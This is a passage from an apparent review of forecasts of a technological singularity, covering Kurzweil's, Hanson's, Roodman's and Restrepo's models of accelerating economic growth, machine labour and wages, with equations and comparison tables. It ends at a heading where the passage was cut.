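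Critics also objected to Kurzweil's charts of milestones, on which the gaps between great events shrink steadily from the origin of life to the personal computer. They argued that he had selected the events and could have selected others. Kurzweil responded by plotting lists from fifteen sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found much the same pattern. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but the sources may all share a bias towards recent events, because people remember the recent past in far more detail than the remote past. Any list with that bias will seem to speed up towards the present.

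The price of computing is better evidence, because dollars and operations don't depend on anyone's sense of what was important. But a measured trend can still end. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that real growth processes follow S-curves. Kurzweil's argument that new technologies take over from old ones is an answer to this, and Moravec noted that engineers had wrongly predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s. The fact that new technologies have kept the trend going before makes it more likely that they will again, but doesn't guarantee it.

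### Dates that have passed and dates still open

| Forecast | Date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: brain-scale computing (10 trillion operations a second) for $10 million | before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec: person-sized robots that do simple chores | 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 | about 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a model of human intelligence from brain scans | mid-2020s | Missed |
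| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Solomonoff: the infinity point | about 2036 | Open |
| Moravec: a robot with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

The price extrapolations were fairly accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got more than 10 trillion operations a second, several years ahead of Moravec's date. His later target of 100 trillion in a cheap home machine by 2030 also looks about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 at $1,599, can do about 80 trillion calculations a second at standard precision. Kurzweil, however, had expected $1,000 to buy more than a hundred times that speed by 2020.

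The forecasts of ability were less accurate. Moravec thought his chore-doing robots would need 5,000 MIPS. Ordinary home computers had passed that well before 2010, but nobody could buy a robot that dusted, delivered packages and took out the rubbish. This is the clearest test of predicting ability from hardware, and the prediction was wrong. Kurzweil's brain-scan forecast was wrong about where the software would come from, even if his date for human-level AI turns out to be close. AI researchers made rapid progress by training large networks on data, without a model of the brain.

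If superhuman machines arrive by 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date, and the price of computing will seem a useful rough guide to the timing. The retina calculation would gain less support, because Vinge's window is 25 years wide and other methods could have produced a date within it. If no such machines exist by the end of 2030, Vinge's forecast will have been wrong, but Moravec's will have another ten years to come true.

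### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

Kurzweil also expected faster computing to raise economic growth. Unlike his dates for AI, this forecast can already be compared with two decades of data. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the US economy would naturally grow by more than the 3.5 per cent a year that policymakers then considered safe. He expected recessions to become shallow and short, and underlying growth to continue "at a double exponential rate", meaning that the percentage rate itself would rise exponentially.

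FAI compared Kurzweil's figure of 3.5 per cent with US growth from 2002 to 2024. Annual growth exceeded it in only two of those 23 years: 2004, early in the housing boom, and 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. Within seven years of the essay, the country had entered its deepest recession since the 1930s. Kurzweil omitted the paragraph about 3.5 per cent from later reprints, and FAI knows of no numerical growth forecast from him after 2005.

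The 3.5 per cent pass mark is FAI's reading of a loosely worded passage, and it is generous, because growth at that rate is too slow to be called a singularity. More than twenty years ago the economist Arnold Kling, who coined the word "Kurzweilomics", considered a more ambitious scenario in which output per person would be over five times as high by 2025. That would have required growth of about 8 per cent a year for two decades, but output per person did not double.

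In his 2024 book, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this a puzzle. His main explanation was that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, leaves out most of the value of digital products. The computer he used as a student cost about $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to GDP, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds a few hundred dollars.

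He valued free services by the time people spent on them. If American users' hours on Facebook in 2020 were worth the minimum wage, the site gave them about $287 billion of benefit. By a similar calculation, all social media gave them over $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue in GDP.

Free services have value, but these figures are too small to hide an acceleration in growth. US output was about $21 trillion in 2019, so an extra trillion would raise it by about 5 per cent. Spread over the 15 years or so in which social media grew, that adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. Even this is probably too high, because a fair comparison would also count the hours people spent on free radio and television in earlier decades.

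FAI offers a simpler explanation for the smartphone: each further tenfold increase in computing power is worth less to its owner than the last. Better entertainment can even lower measured output. The review cites the economist Mark Aguiar and colleagues (2021), whose work suggests that improved video games led young men to work less.

Computing power per dollar rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980 and then grew faster still, without a lasting rise in the growth rate of output. This counts heavily against Kurzweil's version of the forecast, in which better computers speed up the economy as they improve. It counts much less against Vinge's, which depends on machines that surpass people, or Hanson's, in which growth jumps only once machines can replace most workers. But anyone who defends the singularity this way needs evidence other than the price of computing to forecast how fast output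 will grow, though the price might help to estimate when such machines will arrive.

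## Growth history as a forecast, 1993 to 2020

Several researchers looked for evidence of a coming singularity in the history of economic output. Growth has sped up enormously since the Stone Age, and they asked what form that acceleration took and whether it was likely to resume.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the loop behind von Foerster's formula an economic mechanism. In its simplest form, his model makes three assumptions:

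1. Output Y depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land, so that Y = AP^α. The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker has less land to work with.
2. Income per person stays at a subsistence level m. Whenever people earn more than that, the population grows until they no longer do, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798.
3. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, gP.

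Since income per person is Y/P, the second assumption means that AP^(α−1) = m, and so P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, the population grows as the cube of technology, and a 1 per cent improvement supports about 3 per cent more people. Putting in the third assumption gives

(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1−α)

A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. But nobody gets richer, because the extra people absorb every gain.

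Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and compared the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Using figures up to 1960, he estimated b at 1.22 (standard error 0.11), according to Roodman. Another of his regressions gave 1.03.

He also compared populations that had lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by about 1500 they had. Eurasia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering, and then Tasmania, where they used simpler tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out.

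This regional comparison is better evidence for the loop than the world series, in which population and technology both rise over time and either could be driving the other. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size, for example in which animals people could domesticate. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate continents but decided the figures were not good enough. The series for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that fitting it alone changes little.

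### A date from investment returns

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) derived his first date from a model of saving. In the model, investors want a return that compensates them for waiting, and they want more when they expect to be richer later. Hanson set the return r at 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. In 1995, consumption per person was growing at 2 per cent and population at 1.4 per cent, so the return was 5 per cent and total growth was 3.4 per cent.

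Growth was therefore 68 per cent of the return. In the model this ratio, x, equals the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. Writing G for total growth and n for population growth, G = xr and r = 3% + G − n, which together give

G = x(3% − n)/(1 − x)

As x approaches 100 per cent, the growth rate tends to infinity. Investors' impatience no longer holds growth back, and only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson estimated that x was 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995, a rise of about a fifth of a percentage point a year. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent around 2155, and Hanson gave the date as roughly 2150. With population growth unchanged, the economy would grow by 14 per cent a year when x reached 90 per cent, early in the 22nd century, and by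 over 150 per cent a year when x reached 99 per cent.

In a published comment, Bostrom called the extrapolation "especially problematic" because it rested on three data points, leaving out a very crude one for 1750. He also suggested that people might be saving more because they faced less risk of losing their savings to plague or a greedy monarch. Hanson did not dispute the first criticism. He said he had offered the figures mainly to show where the economy stood within his model, and that he was now working on a different model.

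In the essay, Hanson doubted that change would be sudden. He argued that a single technology could start fast growth only if it raised the return on the worst investment that anyone makes, which would require improving almost every kind of capital. He knew of no technology that had done this, but by 2008 he had identified a candidate, machines that could replace human labour.

### Three growth modes

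A different model treated history as a series of exponential growth modes. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) predicted a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In a 2000 paper, he fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output, mostly DeLong's, going back two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred fit of 2000 | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doublings, 2008 article |
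|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | 10 so far |

The simplest way to join the modes is to add them. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest doubles every 15 years. The new sector barely affects total growth at first, but it overtakes the rest in about seven years, after which the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's rate. Hanson suggested that such a sector might be impossible until the economy reached a certain size or density.

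Adding up exponentials fitted the Industrial Revolution only with an extra mode that doubled every 58 years, which he could not interpret and labelled "??". He preferred a formula that allows each transition its own speed:

Y = (X₁^c + X₂^c)^(1/c)

X₁ and X₂ are the outputs of the old and new modes. If c is 1, the two outputs add. A higher c makes the switch between modes sharper, and a c near zero makes it very slow. The best fit gave a c of 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which improved farming and drew workers from it. On this fit, the switch to industry is so slow that its midpoint falls in 2020, so the fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years even though output was doubling only about every 15 years.

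The two versions missed the data by an average of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent. The best simple hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the modes, because each version has eight adjustable constants while a hyperbola has at most three.

Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that growth should be steady within a mode, because the world economy has so many interacting parts that it improves smoothly. Between 1950 and 2003, no single technology visibly changed world growth.

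### Calculating the next doubling time

Going from 250,000 years to 900 is a speed-up of nearly 280 times, which Hanson rounded to 250, and going from 900 to 15 is a speed-up of 60. If the next transition is similar, dividing the present doubling time by these numbers gives the new one:

- 15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months
- 15 years ÷ 250 = about 3 weeks

Hanson's published answer, however, was "from a week to a month". That range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper, which gives 9 to 38 days, but it does not follow from the 15-year doubling time printed next to it in the article. The difference is small beside the size of the claim. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* put the past speed-ups at 150 to 300 times, which would reduce 15 years to between 18 and 37 days.

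He expected the change to unfold quickly, because each earlier transition had taken much less time than the economy needed to double under the old mode. Farming took over within a few millennia and industry within a few centuries. If the next transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years after growth visibly left its normal range. Within two more years, output might be a million times larger.

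There would be little warning. In an example from the 2000 paper, the new growth mode begins to show in 2041. Growth that year is only 6 per cent higher than before, which would mean a rise from 4.7 to 5 per cent, a change that ordinary booms and slumps could easily hide. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. When a reader at Econlib (2008) questioned the idea of output doubling in a month, Arnold Kling replied that the growth of the past 50 years would have seemed ridiculously fast in 1500.

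### Dates from counting doublings

To date the transition, Hanson assumed that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. Foraging had lasted for nine and farming for seven. Industry had already gone through ten by 2008, so by that comparison the next mode was overdue. He got a later date from animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size about 16 times, roughly every 34 million years, before humans appeared. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, it had six left in 2008, so Hanson put the transition at around 2075.

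Six doublings of 15 years each would last until 2098. The earlier date makes sense only if growth keeps speeding up towards the 6.3-year doubling time, as it does in the 2000 paper, where the same comparison gave 2072. If output instead doubles every 20 to 23 years, as it has recently, the sixteenth doubling ends between about 2130 and 2145.

The paper shows how much the date depends on the method:

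| Method | Compared with earlier human modes | Compared with brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Modes added together | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred fit, counting the growth each mode brought | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred fit, counting doublings of the dominant mode | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Hanson tested the fits by using only the data up to 1900. The added modes predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and it rose 37-fold. The preferred fit predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates. But the industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether the method can predict a transition before it begins.

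A harder test is to imagine someone using the method in 1700. Farming became the dominant mode in about 4900 BCE. If it lasted nine doublings, as foraging had, at 900 years each, it would end in about 3200 CE. The forecaster would then have expected a second 250-fold speed-up, which would cut the doubling time to 3.6 years. Industry arrived about 1,500 years earlier than this forecast and brought slower growth. An error of 1,500 years is large, but it is fewer than two farming doublings, and the same number of 15-year doublings would take about 25 years.

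### One accelerating curve

Christiano read the same history as a single curve. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he measured time in doublings instead of years and found that about half of history fell within the rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so it makes little sense to describe history as long steady periods with rare jumps. He thought that within 20 to 80 years the economy would probably be doubling every few years.

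In his illustration, output doubles in ten years, then five, two and one, with the one-year doubling ending in 2043. He had little idea whether the sequence would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. People would get more warning in this scenario than in Hanson's, because growth would have to pass through 7 per cent and then 15 per cent a year before output doubled every year.

The two forecasts become similar when extended far enough. In an online debate, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman pointed out that Hanson could have carried his reasoning further. If the next mode doubles output every few weeks, nine doublings take only months, and the mode after that might double it in hours or less. If this sequence continued, with each mode far shorter than the last, output would also reach infinity at a finite date. But Hanson expected physical limits to stop growth within a few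 decades of the next transition.

Roodman's own model adds chance to the hyperbolic equation:

dY = (aY^(1+b) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+b)) dW

The term with a is the feedback from output to growth, δ is a constant rate of decay or growth, dW is a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the strength of the shocks. Shocks matter more here than in an ordinary growth model because a lucky one makes the economy larger, which speeds up its later growth, while an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

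Roodman chose the constants that made the recorded sequence of outputs most probable, taking each observation as the starting point for the next. He then calculated when output would become infinite across all the histories that could follow from 2019. Half of them do so by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data give other medians:

| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
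| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered by their estimated uncertainty | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised by that amount | 2043 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

In the preferred version, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation is right, so it is almost no guide to how confident to be in the forecast.

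### Roodman's doubts

The usual forecast is that population growth will slow and world economic growth will settle at 2.5 per cent or less. Roodman called this the inside view and wanted to challenge it with an outside view, based on how growth rates have changed in the past. He did not present 2047 as his own expectation.

Roodman mainly argues that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so doubling the workers, machines and ideas more than doubles output. If output then pays for more of all three, growth accelerates or collapses. In standard models, growth stays constant only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a constant rate. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent.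 Roodman knew of no simple theory that explained this steadiness and thought it might be temporary.

But he also reported where his model fits badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the range the model gave for each date, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. Such runs should be rare if the shocks are independent, as the equation assumes. When fitted to the full million-year series, the model gives a 98 per cent chance that the economy of one million BCE would never have taken off. When he fitted income per person instead of total output, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE.

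Ben Garfinkel, whose paper prompted the online debate, doubted that one variable, a few fixed constants and some noise could describe ten thousand years of varied history. He suspected that growth before the modern period was irregular and stayed below some rough maximum rate. His paper mostly attacked the claim that the growth rate is proportional to output (b = 1), as Kremer had found for population. Roodman replied that any b above zero, including his own estimate of 0.55, leads to a singularity. But he accepted that growth might speed up in episodes, and he put "significant weight" on the possibility that all of these episodes are over. He still thought that even a small chance that the hyperbolic model was right should make people take extreme outcomes more seriously.

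### How good the ancient figures are

Economists have had to estimate world output before modern times because nobody measured it then. The economic historian Angus Maddison went back to the year 1, and DeLong went back to one million BCE by working from population. DeLong found that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He then applied that relation to earlier periods. Roodman objected that the relation came from a time when people were escaping subsistence, and might not hold for a time when nearly everyone lived at subsistence. By DeLong's method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, but Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

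Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person a year for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates. Most of the ancient output series is therefore a population estimate multiplied by a nearly constant guess at income. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures. One standard database gives a margin of error of 25 per cent either way for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE.

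For earlier dates, researchers multiplied the area that people occupied by a guess at population density. Hanson took one of his two earliest figures, half a million people about 750,000 years ago, from such a calculation by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. When Roodman redid the multiplication, he got 9.65 million, and Weiss assumed that his own paper contained an error. Hanson's other early figure, 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about our ancestors' breeding population, which may have been smaller than the total population. If the total was 100,000, the number of foragers doubled only about five times before farming began, or once every 375,000 years or so.

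In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on these early periods "pretty poor". He noted that better data could test his model's implication that foragers' abilities grew fairly smoothly apart from temporary disasters.

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on Roodman's date, because the recent centuries largely determine it. They matter much more to the dispute over whether growth accelerated in steps or along a smooth curve. That depends on whether growth was steady between 5000 BCE and 1700 or already rising, and the figures are too rough to settle it. Garfinkel's paper gathered radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in several regions, which favours steps, at least for farming. Roodman thought this evidence was the best part of the paper.

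### Two transitions and a slowdown

Hanson's forecast rests on two past speed-ups in economic growth, one of 60 times and one of 250 times. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution, the chance that it falls between those two is only one in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one in size. It could easily be smaller, and a tenfold speed-up would leave the economy doubling every 18 months.

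Hanson also chose the modes with hindsight. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, looked at productivity instead of output and found that its yearly gains stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Hanson's preferred fit has one transition in that period, and his alternative has two. His date of 2075 also depends on counting the growth of animal brains as a mode, although he admitted that brain size is not directly comparable with world output. He argued that we would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, but that it also seemed foolish to ignore the few patterns we have.

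The slowdown since the 1960s is a more serious problem for the curve than for the steps. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* calculated that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The reader argued that this had never happened before and that growth might already have peaked. Christiano had acknowledged forty years of slowing growth in the essay, but he thought that projecting those years forward indefinitely was even more speculative than projecting the long acceleration. Growth also slowed at times in the older record. Hanson found that output had swung around his fitted modes over periods of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, about as long as one farming doubling. None of these swings lasted for three doublings, though, and the recent slowdown has a known cause, because falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop.

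A period without acceleration is compatible with a steady growth mode, but Hanson's preferred fit predicted a rising rate. The formula gives growth of 5.7 per cent a year in 2020, the midpoint of its industrial transition, and higher rates after that. Actual growth has been between 3 and 3.5 per cent. Part of the gap comes from DeLong's series, which quadruples the growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. That adjustment adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year over the two centuries, so actual growth is still well below the fitted rate after allowing for it.

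## Machine workers and the place of humans, 1998 to 2026

Falling birth rates broke the loop that had sped up growth in the past, so another speed-up needs a different mechanism. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) proposed that this mechanism could be machines that can do human jobs. He announced on a mailing list that, in a standard growth model, such machines could easily raise the growth rate tenfold or more, while wages fell as fast as computer prices.

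Machines need only match people to speed up growth, because they remove the shortage of workers. An article from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes the need for people as the fundamental speed limit on growth.

### A growth model with machine labour

A later version of the paper gives the model in full. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output:

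Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1 per cent more labour gives α per cent more output. Hanson changes the model by counting machine workers U as labour alongside human workers H, so that L = H + U.

While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers cost no more than human workers, firms keep buying them as long as they are worth the price. From then on, human wages fall with the price of computers.

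Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Steady growth g is then

- before machine workers: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)
- after machine workers: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Human population growth has dropped out of the second formula. Labour's exponent α now multiplies the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

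Hanson chose values that he considered cautious: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β, 0.02 for γ, technology improving by 1 per cent a year, population growing by 1.5 per cent a year and computer prices halving every two years. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months.

Almost all of that increase comes from cheaper computing. If computer prices stopped falling, the second formula would give 4.3 per cent growth, no faster than before. Machine workers alone do not speed up growth in this model because Hanson assumed diminishing returns. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 per cent.

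The trend in prices therefore matters. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite figures for microprocessors, whose performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. At 8 per cent, Hanson's model gives growth of about 13 per cent a year and a doubling every five years, which is much faster than today but well short of explosive growth. But graphics processors kept improving for longer, and better algorithms also make machine work cheaper. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped the training of language models as much as having 22,000 times the computing would have.

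The result is just as sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by a fifth, the doubling time fell below six months. In another version, where technology improves with production experience, cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate. No economist can measure an exponent that precisely, so this version is little use for predicting a growth rate.

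### The factory argument

In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson gave a simpler argument for much faster doubling. He wrote that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything factories need, the economy could double every few months. They can't do this today because they need people, whose numbers take decades to double.

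Suppose a plant costs $120 million to build and produces $40 million of goods a month. Its output equals its cost after three months. If all the output goes into new plants that start work immediately, capacity doubles sooner, in about two months, because the new plants also help to build plants.

But the plant also buys parts, materials and electricity, and its suppliers have to double too. If their plants cost another $360 million, the whole chain costs $480 million and takes a year to produce output worth that much. Construction also takes time. The table shows how these delays change the doubling time.

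| Time to make own cost | Construction time | Share of output reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | all | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1 year | all | 7 months |
| 1 year | none | all | 8 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | all | 15 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | half | 2 years |

Even the last row implies growth of about 42 per cent a year, which counts as explosive, so the factory argument supports explosive growth more firmly than it supports a doubling in weeks. The argument still depends on which capital a machine economy needs. Machine workers could do without houses and schools, but they would need power stations and mines, which take years to build and longer to earn back their cost.

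The example also assumes that the thousandth plant is as productive as the first, whereas Hanson's growth model has diminishing returns. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on land, energy and raw materials. Hanson accepts that energy or materials might eventually run short, but he thinks a machine economy would have plenty of room to grow first, partly because it would not need nature and so would not suffer from environmental damage. Growth this fast might soon use up that room. Ten doublings at three months each would take two and a half years and need about a thousand times as much energy and material, unless each unit of output used less.

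### Tasks as land, machines as a rising sea

Wages can rise for a long time while machines take over jobs, and then collapse. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained this by picturing all tasks as a landscape. The ground is higher where people have a greater advantage over machines, so gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are in the hills. The sea covers the tasks that machines do best. As machines get cheaper or better, the water rises and covers more tasks.

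His growth model contains a formula for the same idea. At the shoreline a person and a machine cost the same for the same work, so

wage = cost of one machine × number of machines that match one person at the shoreline

Cheaper machines pull wages down. But the rising water also drives people uphill, to tasks where each of them is worth more machines. Suppose the cost of a machine falls to a quarter of what it was:

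| Ground | Machines that match one person at the new shoreline | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | 8 times as many | double |
| Gentle slope | 3 times as many | fall by a quarter |
| Flat | the same number | fall by three-quarters |

The middle row comes from one of Hanson's examples, in which machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles over that time, but wages fall by a quarter.

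Hanson expected machines to take over most tasks at about the same time if the cheapest smart machines were whole brain emulations, since copies of people would be close to human ability at most tasks. Machines with uneven abilities would take over more gradually. In both cases the formula gives a single wage for everyone, because Hanson assumed that any worker can move to any job. In reality, a typist who can't cook gains nothing from higher pay for chefs.

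### Retirement in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society built on machine workers called "ems", which are emulated people. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. Ems displace humans in most jobs, and the economy may double every few weeks.

According to Hanson's summary for MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and most are copies of the best few hundred humans. They live in a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Competition pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. The em era may last only a year or two, which would be a thousand years or more to a typical em. Hanson does not claim to know what comes next.

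In Hanson's em economy, all humans quickly have to retire. They are peripheral to production and earn almost nothing from work, but they live comfortably on their investments in that economy, and collectively they are rich and rapidly get richer. Hanson compared their place to that of foragers and subsistence farmers in today's industrial world.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post on Econlib (2016), called this a bizarre definition of "marginalized". He asked readers to suppose that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Nobody would call them marginal, he argued, even if none of them ran a company. Caplan had earlier summed up his forecast on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that living standards rise as populations grow, whereas Malthus expected population growth to keep people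 poor. In Caplan's forecast, humans prosper because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages.

### Restrepo's wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a less bleak result for wages than Hanson, though not for labour's share of income. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that people find out how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing, and that the world's stock of computing keeps growing. If machines then do some of every kind of work, output is

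Y = A(Q + S)

In Restrepo's model, Q is the stock of computing, S is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Workers earn A times the computing needed to replace them. As Q grows and S stays the same, labour's share of income, S/(Q + S), falls towards zero. Wages stay above zero but no longer rise with output. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in his model "we would not be missed".

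By his own figures, the share could take a long time to fall. He puts the world's computing at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computing power of all existing machines. Labour's share would fall to 1 per cent only after machine computing had grown about eight-million-fold, which takes 23 doublings. The share could fall much sooner if machines can do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses. But on these numbers, people could still earn most income for years after machines became able to do every job.

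Restrepo also argues that total wages could not end up lower than in an economy without such machines. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone where nobody used the machines, they would produce and earn as much as they did before the machines existed. Workers in a competitive economy earn what they add to output. If they earned less outside the zone than inside it, moving them in would raise total output, and a competitive economy would not leave that gain unused.

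The argument applies to workers as a group, not to every individual. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, each person's pay changes gradually. If missing algorithms limit it, a group of workers can see their pay drop overnight when somebody automates the last task that only they performed. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, so workers might not benefit from a move from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one.

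A more serious problem is that the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for land, energy and materials. Restrepo accepts that his argument would then fail for wages, but he expects machines to expand the supply of land and energy. Wages and the returns to land combined would still rise, he notes, but this would not help workers who own no land.

Fixed resources also explain much of the difference between wages in Hanson's model and in Restrepo's. In Restrepo's model, a unit of computing produces just as much when there are a billion times as many units, so the work it replaces keeps its value. In Hanson's model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because the machines share fixed resources.

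| Model | Wages once machines can do the work | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, no jobs only for humans | halve every two years | falls towards zero |
| Hanson, some jobs only for humans | drop at first, then rise with output | small but steady |
| Restrepo, only labour and computing scarce | level off, with the total no lower than without the machines | falls towards zero |
| Restrepo, other resources scarce too | may fall | falls towards zero |

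In the first row, ten years of 45 per cent growth would multiply output by about 90. A wage of $60,000 would shrink to less than $2,000.

### Comparative advantage and human-made services

Economists often object that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin discuss the argument using a common metaphor that compares people beside machines to ants. Machine time has other uses, so trading with people might still be worthwhile.

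Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 1,000 designs or 10 haircuts, and a person can produce one design or one haircut. Each haircut takes machine time that could have produced 100 designs, or a person's time that could have produced only one, so people should cut hair. Nobody will pay more than the price of 100 designs for a haircut, because above that price machines would cut hair too. An hour of a person's work can never earn more than six minutes of machine time. If machine time rents for $100 an hour, the person earns at most $10 an hour, and if the rent falls to $1, at most ten cents.

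Restrepo explains why only work that growth does not depend on could remain exclusively human. If machines did some of the tasks essential to growth and people did the rest, the machines' output would keep growing and the people's would not. The economy would run short of what people produce, so machines would take on some of that work as well.

The paper claims that much of today's work "may never be automated". Such work would pay less than the cost of the computing needed to replace it, which is partly why people would keep these jobs. Fortune (2026) overstated the paper's claim by reporting as a finding that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough.

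Demand for services performed by people protects wages better, because a machine cannot satisfy it at any price. Hanson suggested that customers might value being served by a person as a mark of status. If such jobs kept the exponent on human labour at 0.05 rather than zero, his economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. If the exponent fell from 0.25 to 0.05 all at once, wages would drop by four-fifths. They would then grow with output and return to their old level in about five and a half years.

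Nobody knows how large this demand would be. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value for the human struggle and achievement. According to the Niskanen Center's article, yoga tapes seem to have increased demand for yoga instructors. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a therapist program that never tires, knows its user perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. His reply is more convincing for medicine and therapy, where people mainly want a result, than for sport, where they want to watch people. But sport supports few careers, because millions can watch the same players.

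### People who own no capital

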